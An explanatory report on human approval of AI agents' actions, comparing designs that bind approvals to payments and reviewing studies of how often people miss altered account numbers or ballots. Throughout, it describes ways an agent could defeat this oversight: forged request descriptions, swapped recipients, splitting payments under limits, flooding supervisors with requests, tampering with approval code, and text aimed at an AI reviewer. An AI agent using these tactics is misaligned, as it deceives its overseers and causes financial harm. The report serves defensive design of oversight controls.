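| ASU | A digest of the whole action | The gateway | Anyone with the approver's public key |
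| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The purchase, or limits on later purchases | A trusted display, which the developer supplies | Anyone with the approver's public key |
| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | Nothing; the system stores a digest with the approval | The application that uses it | Someone who trusts the system's log |
| SUDP | A digest of the operation | The design leaves this open | Anyone with the approver's public key |
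| CIBA with detailed requests | Nothing; a server issues an access token | An approval app, with details from the requesting system | Someone who trusts the server's records |

The last column mostly follows from the first, because outsiders can check a signature without trusting whoever stores it.

In the tests, *AP2* version 0.2.0 rejected every attempt to change the amount, currency or payee of a signed purchase. Its sample card is weaker than its signatures because the card can make two merchants look the same.

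*ADR 0030* is a design document that Microsoft accepted in June 2026 for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) presents as a way to enforce rules on agents and audit them. Kodathala and colleagues considered *ADR 0030* the strongest outside design they tested. It refused changed actions, accepted each approval only once, and did not count a language model's answer as a human approval. But it has its own way of writing decimal numbers. Three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a program written in another language, so that program would reject a genuine approval. This failure is safe, but avoiding it requires both sides to use exactly the same format.

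According to an undated guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit was in public preview in 2026 and enforces its rules in Python code, not in the operating system's kernel. The guide also says that the toolkit's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. Doing so makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the code that checks approvals.

*SUDP*, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (2026), is the closest to ASU. The approver signs a digest of the operation with a passkey, and a separate custodian performs the operation instead of the agent. SUDP is a specification with outlined proofs, and nobody has published measurements of it.

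*CIBA*, short for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, is the oldest of the four. Its core specification has been final since 2021, and the login company Auth0 offers it for agents. The user approves each action on a separate device, and a server then issues a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. The requesting system's software supplies the details on the screen, so if the agent can influence that software, the user may approve a false description.

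ADR 0030 would probably be enough to stop a changed account number, as long as the agent can't reach the system that runs it. A company that may have to prove to a bank or court who approved a payment needs a design with a signature.

### Standing permissions

A supervisor who approves the same supplier's invoice every week may want to approve the next few in advance. Advance approval deliberately loosens the binding, so the designer has to decide which values may change from one invoice to the next.

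European payment law has two arrangements that let a bank skip the identity check on later payments. A payer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip the check for any later payment to that payee. The payer can also set up a series of payments with the same payee and amount, and the bank has to check only the first. The European Commission requires the identity check whenever a payer creates or changes either arrangement, so an agent can't add a payee to the list without it. The April 2026 text from the Council of the EU would also allow recurring transfers with varying amounts, if the payer has agreed in advance to the circumstances in which the amounts may vary.

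When the supervisor ticks "allow similar" on the card in ASU, the gateway, not the agent, writes the permission from the approved action, and the phone signs its digest as *g* in the challenge. Recipients, accounts, web addresses and file locations must stay exactly the same. Only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length, may change. The permission applies to one tool in one session, expires at a set time, and limits the number of uses and the total amount.

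This still leaves room for harm. An agent with permission to pay the supplier again could pay the same invoice twice, because both payments would go to the right account and stay under the cap. An agent with permission to email status reports to a client could put confidential information in the next one, and the formal proof doesn't cover free text.

In the simulations described earlier, "allow similar" protected the approver who overlooks details, because the gateway compared the recipients itself. But it harmed the careless approver, whose single tick also approved later requests.

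Each result comes from only 20 trials and depends on an assumed level of carelessness. The protection against changed recipients is more dependable because it follows from the rule that recipients can't change. A designer could reduce the harm from careless ticks by offering the box only after the supervisor has approved several similar requests one by one, though a supervisor who never reads the requests would still be offered it.

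Binding doesn't stop an agent from splitting a 40,000-euro payment into four smaller ones. By default, ASU asks for a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, even if a standing permission would cover the next action. Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that tried to move 500 dollars in payments of 50. It always succeeded without such a limit and never with one. AP2 lets users set a budget for later purchases, but it limits total spending only if the developer's software keeps a running total. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it.

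### Delay and expiry

Binding keeps the action the same, but circumstances can change between the approval and the payment. Suppose the supervisor approves the payment at ten, and at eleven a colleague pays the same invoice by hand. At noon the agent returns with its identifier. The order hasn't changed and the signature is valid, so the gateway pays the supplier a second time.

An expiry time limits this risk. ASU includes it in the descriptor, so the agent can't extend it without changing the digest. If relevant facts change at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that at least one has changed after *t* hours is

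1 − e^(−λt)

If a relevant change happens every 100 hours on average, an invented figure, the chance of one occurring after approval is about 0.2 percent within ten minutes and 21 percent within a day. A short expiry time therefore reduces the risk a lot, but it requires more repeat approvals. If the bank's system is down for an hour, every payment approved just before the failure needs a new approval, and supervisors who keep seeing the same card may stop reading it.

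Conditions can change before an approval expires. In the tank example, heating is safe only below 5 bar, and the pressure may rise within seconds. A better approval would allow heating to 60 degrees only if the pressure is below 5 bar when heating starts. The equipment that carries out the command would then read the pressure itself. Kodathala and colleagues mention a related design, AID-Guard, that rechecks an approved request and the state of the service at the moment of execution.

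What a name refers to can change after approval. For example, a *symbolic link* is a file name that points to another file, and somebody can redirect it once the action has been approved. In the tests, this always worked against approvals that covered a whole session and never against designs that bound the approval to the action. If the gateway's own computer carries out the action, ASU replaces the link with the real file's location before computing the digest. Similarly, the descriptor for a payment has to contain the account number. If it contained only "Supplier A" and the bank looked up the account when it paid, a change to the supplier file after approval would redirect the money without changing the digest.

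A script can change while its file location stays the same, so an approval to run it should also include a hash of its contents. For the invoice, the descriptor could include the condition that it is still unpaid, which the gateway would check just before paying. The gateway would have to rely on records that the agent can't edit, or the agent could mark a paid invoice as unpaid and have it paid twice.

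## Whether approvers notice what is wrong

The bank can pay the wrong account even when the display and the binding both work. This happens if the card correctly shows the account ending in 81 and the supervisor approves it without noticing that the supplier's account ends in 27. Researchers have tested how often people catch errors like this, mostly with bank customers and voters, and in most of the tests many people missed them.

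### Bank customers and account numbers

Some banks confirm a transfer by texting the customer a code, along with the amount and the receiving account number. The customer should check the amount and account number before typing the code into the computer. In *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang tested whether people do this. When they changed half of the eight digits in the account number, 21 percent of participants failed to notice. When they changed only one digit, 61 percent failed to notice.

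Haupert's German thesis on mobile banking, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019), gives more details of this 2008 experiment. The 92 participants, mostly students, each had to make ten transfers on a simulated banking site, and the researchers altered two of the ten. The messages came by email instead of text. Many people dropped out, so only 75 faced the one-digit change and 53 the larger one.

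Those participants knew that the study was about security, which probably made them more careful than usual. Haupert and Gabert (2019) avoided this in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* by letting participants believe that the study was about ease of use. They asked 100 employees of a German software company to pay two invoices. For the second payment, each person used the same confirmation method as at their own bank (text message, card reader or app).

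When a participant submitted the second payment, software on the computer replaced the account number with one that differed in 16 of its 22 characters. The phone or card reader accurately showed the new number, since the payment would go to that account, and the computer's confirmation page showed it too. Only the invoice still had the right number. Of the 100 participants, 82 confirmed the payment without noticing.

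The researchers also recorded who reopened the invoice while confirming the payment.

| Second payment | Noticed the change | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened the invoice | 14 | 5 |
| Did not reopen it | 4 | 77 |

The table may overstate how much the invoice itself helped, because careful people are more likely to reopen it. But the confirmation page seems to have mattered too. For the first payment, which nobody altered, the page showed no payment details, and 35 people reopened the invoice. For the second payment, which had been altered, the page did show details, and 24 of those 35 did not reopen the invoice, apparently because the details gave them something easier to compare with. Of those 24, 21 missed the change.

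Real banks encourage the same mistake. Most of the banks in Haupert's spot checks repeat the payment details on the confirmation page, although banks' terms require customers to check the details against what they meant to pay. A supervisor who compares the approval card with the agent's dashboard makes a similar mistake. A company could keep the order's details off the dashboard until the supervisor has decided, so that the invoice is the obvious thing to check the card against.

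Technical knowledge helped somewhat. Of the 74 participants with IT jobs, 77 percent missed the change, compared with 96 percent of the other 26. In a smaller laboratory study by Hartl and Schmuntzsch (2016), which Haupert describes, 25 participants did three banking tasks, each with a different attack. One attack secretly changed the payee and the amount of a transfer, and participants missed it in 71 percent of cases. Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch (2017), in *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking*, report that 28 percent of participants used the code without checking the amount or the account number.

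It's uncertain how much of this applies to a trained supervisor. Someone who approves payments for a living has more practice than a bank customer, and their employer can require them to open the invoice every time. The participants also had no money of their own at stake. But they had typed the correct account number themselves a minute earlier, whereas a supervisor sees a number the agent entered, which probably makes the supervisor's task harder.

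### Voters and printed ballots

In many American polling places, voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. If somebody tampers with the machine so that it prints the wrong choices, a recount won't reveal it, because only the voter knows which choices the ballot should show.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines to change one of the 13 races on every printed ballot, and told the 241 participants that the study was testing the usability of a new type of machine. Of the participants given no special instructions, 40 percent looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

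The researchers then tried several ways to make people check.

| Instruction | Participants | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 12.9% |
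| Written list of candidates, and the reminder after printing | 13 | 38.5% |
| Written list of candidates, and the question after printing | 21 | 85.7% |

The sign and the early reminder made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. Speaking to people while they held the printout worked somewhat better. Giving people a list of candidates to vote for and then asking whether they had reviewed each selection produced a large improvement. Eight of the 34 people who received a list voted differently from it, and only one of those eight noticed the error. This suggests the list helped because people could compare the printout with it. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

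Low detection could mean that people can't find the errors or that they don't look. To find out which, Kortum et al. (2020) held a mock election with 108 participants. They concluded in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum et al. (2022) required participants to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from. The participants made four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

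Those participants knew they were looking for changes, so the result shows how well people can check when made to, rather than how they ordinarily behave. Appel's *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in which half the voters at a real polling place didn't inspect their ballots at all. The other half looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, though the ballot had 18 contests.

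Names are also easier to compare than numbers. Most of the bank customers in the 2008 experiment missed a single changed digit, even though they knew the experiment was about security. A supervisor who carefully checks a twenty-digit account number may therefore make more mistakes than a voter who checks names.

Even a low detection rate can expose an error that happens many times. If a supervisor noticed only 6.6 percent of altered payments, and noticed each one independently, the chance of catching at least one out of 20 would be

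1 − (1 − 0.066)²⁰ ≈ 0.74

Once the supervisor had caught one altered payment, the company could check the others. This helps little if the first altered payment is the one for 40,000 euros.

### Habituation and automation bias

A supervisor should at first do better than voters, who check only once every year or two and without training. But a supervisor sees the same kind of screen every day, and people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call *habituation*. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention much better.

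An approval screen can't change its appearance much, because the supervisor has to recognise it and find the account number quickly. But it could highlight whatever differs from the last payment to the same supplier.

*Things that Make us Stupid*, a set of lecture slides, describes train drivers who became so used to the starting bell that they pulled away as soon as they heard it. The railway changed the procedure in 1980, after an accident that killed seven people. A supervisor who presses "approve" whenever a card appears has learned the same kind of reflex, though the train example is an illustration rather than an experiment.

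*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists classified about 80 percent of the X-rays correctly, whatever their level of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 46 percent.

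This is probably the best evidence on trained supervisors, since the radiologists were professionals doing a familiar task. Their experience protected them only partly. A supervisor whose agent has been right for months is in much the same position, because each request also implies that the payment is correct.

People may even blame themselves for a machine's error. In the voting experiment, 44 participants wrote in a survey that their ballot had changed, and five of them thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

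### Simulated people and language models

Kodathala and colleagues report the most detailed results on approving the actions of AI agents, but instead of people they used programs that imitate human approvers and, in a separate experiment, language models.

One program compared every visible field with what the user's task required. When the agent claimed to be doing the task but requested something else, 54 percent of attacks succeeded with requester-written cards and 3 percent with action-derived cards. All of the attacks in that 3 percent were actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. Kodathala and colleagues describe this program as better than any person, so its result is an upper limit on how well people would do. In a smaller set of scripted tests, a program that sometimes overlooked details let through every forged description on the requester-written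 card and 10 percent on the action-derived card.

Both programs relied on the trusted fields. The better card didn't help the program that believed the agent's explanation.

In the other experiment, 15 language models judged 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones. They caught 30 percent of the malicious requests with the agent's description alone and 98 percent with the action-derived card. No model caught more than 52 percent from the description or less than 90 percent from the card. With the card, the models did worst when the agent had swapped in a plausible value, such as another reasonable-looking recipient, but they still caught 88 percent of those requests.

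The card also made the models refuse 16 percent of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the description. Placeholder text, the flaw in the test material, caused most of these refusals. Without them, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

These results matter for companies that use a model as the approver, which some already do. They are weak evidence about human approvers, because the models received the user's original request with the card and read both every time. Most of the bank customers in Haupert and Gabert's experiment never reopened the invoice.

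### Request flooding

An agent that gets a refusal can ask again. If a supervisor misses a bad request with probability *a*, and the agent can try *n* times, the chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If *a* is 20 percent, an invented figure, the chance of at least one approval is 49 percent with three tries and 99 percent with twenty. *Request flooding* exploits this by sending so many requests that the supervisor eventually approves one. The formula assumes that the supervisor stays equally careful throughout, which is optimistic. Similarly, when an attacker can repeatedly prompt an app's users to confirm a login, some eventually approve one they didn't start.

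The toolkits developers use to build agents offer little protection against flooding. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the toolkit configurations they audited, and none of the seven limited the number of waiting requests. In five of them, the agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn. Microsoft does not claim that its approval design, ADR 0030, controls flooding, and its software opened 50 requests without blocking any.

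ASU has four limits by default:

- only one request per session can wait for an answer, and identical repeats merge into it;
- each session can make at most six requests a minute;
- at most three requests can wait for the same user across all sessions;
- three refusals lock out the requester.

Flooding always succeeded against the simulated approver who overlooks details when the limits were off, and succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time when they were on. A lockout after three refusals gives the agent up to three chances, and the formula gives a similar success rate if the approver misses 20 percent of bad requests. These rates depend on assumed levels of carelessness and come from only 20 trials each, but limits of this kind clearly reduce the agent's chances without making the supervisor better at judging each request.

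A stricter lockout would help more. A company could stop the agent after a single refusal until someone finds out why it made the request. But a supervisor may become reluctant to refuse if they know it will halt the day's payments. It would make sense to separate "I refuse this" from "I need more information", so that only the first stops the agent.

### How often to ask

Frequent approval requests encourage habituation, but an action that never needs approval gets no check. Kodathala and colleagues explored this trade-off with a fatigue model based on assumptions, without measurements of real people. In the model, each request during a session of ten tasks makes the simulated approver more likely to approve the next one.

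| When the system asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

The selective rule did slightly better than the other two, but most of its failures weren't caused by fatigue. In 25 percent of sessions, the attack succeeded because the rule allowed the harmful action without asking. In about another 6 percent, the approver saw the attack and let it through. A rule that also covered emails to outsiders or deleted files might have done better. The three rules rank differently under other fatigue settings, so a company can't use the table to choose between them.

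A company can reduce the number of approval requests by giving the agent fewer powers. If the agent can pay only suppliers on a list it can't edit, it needs approval mainly when someone wants to add a supplier, which is also when the supervisor most needs to look closely.

On tasks without attacks, ASU requested approval about 0.75 times per task, and as often as 1.6 times in one group of tests. At 0.75 requests per task, an agent that did 40 tasks a day would make about 30 requests, which may already be too many to check carefully.

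### Making the supervisor compare

*Active comparison* means that the supervisor can't approve without using an independent source, such as the invoice. It has the best support of any measure here. People who had to compare their ballots with a list were almost perfect at detecting errors, and giving people a list and asking them a direct question raised reporting from 6.6 to 85.7 percent. Most of the bank customers who reopened the invoice also noticed the change.

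The card can require a comparison by hiding part of the account number and having the supervisor type the missing digits from the invoice. Haupert suggests a similar check for saved payees on banking sites, where the customer would type part of the number by hand, but he didn't test it. The digits must not appear on the agent's computer, or the supervisor will copy them from there.

Comparison takes time. In the voting study, people who noticed the error took 121 seconds on average between printing and submitting the ballot, and the others took 43 seconds. Alzomai and colleagues expect people to become careless if they have to make a tedious comparison for every bank transfer. They propose photographing the computer's screen with a phone, which would read the account number and compare it with the bank's message. In their trial, the phone read 49 of 60 photographs correctly.

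A supervisor would have to use the phone to photograph the invoice rather than the computer's screen, because the agent controls the screen. If trusted software can already fetch the invoice from an archive, it can compare the numbers without a photograph, and the supervisor needs to look only at payments that don't match. Neither method helps if the invoice is false. Haupert points out that criminals who control a mailbox can alter invoices before the customer sees them, and then every comparison succeeds.

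### Refusal by default and time to decide

When refusal is the default, an unanswered request expires and nothing happens. On the voting machines, by contrast, a voter who did nothing about an error had accepted it. Refusal by default clearly helps when the supervisor is away or distracted. It doesn't stop a supervisor from pressing "approve" out of habit, and there is little direct evidence on whether a more prominent "refuse" button changes that. Refusal by default can cause harm in emergencies, so emergency actions need separate rules.

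Interrupting people may matter more than the default. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Egelman and colleagues on fraudulent websites, in which people were far more likely to heed a warning that interrupted them than one they could ignore. Their own results with a sign and spoken reminders are consistent with this. But frequent interruptions become routine. Haupert describes a 2007 experiment in which 67 bank customers saw increasingly alarming security warnings, and many logged in anyway.

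A designer could also disable the "approve" button for the first ten seconds. The timings from the voting study don't show that a delay causes people to notice anything, although they seem to support the idea. People who check carefully take longer, but someone forced to wait may not use the time to check.

Response times can help identify approvals given without a check. A supervisor who approves a new account within two seconds can't have compared twenty digits with an invoice. The approval device could record response times and prompt the supervisor to check again after a very fast approval. This is only a rough test, since a supervisor who responds slowly may have been away from the device rather than checking the details.

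### Test requests with known errors

A supervisor's approval rate doesn't show how carefully they check. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad, a supervisor who catches all 10 approves 99 percent of the requests, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100 percent. To measure how many bad requests a supervisor catches, the company has to know which ones are bad, so the experiments on bank customers and voters all planted errors.

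A company can do the same by occasionally sending a request that it knows to be wrong. This would measure its own supervisors on its own screens, which no study of students or voters can do. The results need careful reading, however. Someone who catches 20 test errors out of 20 looks excellent, but a supervisor who misses 14 percent of errors would also have a perfect score about 5 percent of the time:

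(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Regular tests may also keep supervisors alert, because supervisors see errors more often than they would from real attacks alone. The human studies described here didn't test this. Supervisors could learn what test errors look like and miss other kinds, so the test errors should vary and include small ones, such as a single changed digit.

The main danger is that a test is treated as real. In 1979, a training tape put a false missile attack on NORAD's live display. The payment service must reject every test request, even if a supervisor approves it. The agent must not be able to mark its own requests as tests, because a supervisor who notices a suspicious payment might then dismiss it as a test.

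### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if they can catch errors that the first one misses. In the calculations for several reviewers, most of that benefit disappeared when they all saw the same false screen. Reviewers may also share habits. If both compare the card with the dashboard instead of the invoice, both will miss what 82 of Haupert and Gabert's 100 participants missed.

In the voting study, Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters were more likely to notice an error on their own ballot if someone voting at the same time had noticed one. They found no significant effect. The voters weren't reviewing each other's ballots, so we can infer little from this about two supervisors who look at the same request.

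A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's approval may rely on it, as the radiologists relied on the AI system's suggestions. It therefore seems sensible to hide each reviewer's answer until both have decided and to have each find the invoice separately. This roughly doubles the work, so most companies would probably do this only for large payments and new accounts.

A language model could be the additional reviewer. It doesn't get tired, and the 15 models did very well with the action-derived card. But the values the agent chooses appear on the card, and they could contain text written to influence the model. Kodathala and colleagues tested fixed attacks, not an attacker who keeps adjusting the request until the model accepts it. It is safest to let the model stop or question a request but never replace the person's approval. Even then, a supervisor who knows that a model has checked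 the payment may read it less carefully.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the article, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

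An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say what share of errors overseers must catch. If a provider tries to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, the warning may do little, since a sign telling voters to check their ballots had almost no effect. Test requests would give the provider better evidence that its overseers can catch errors.
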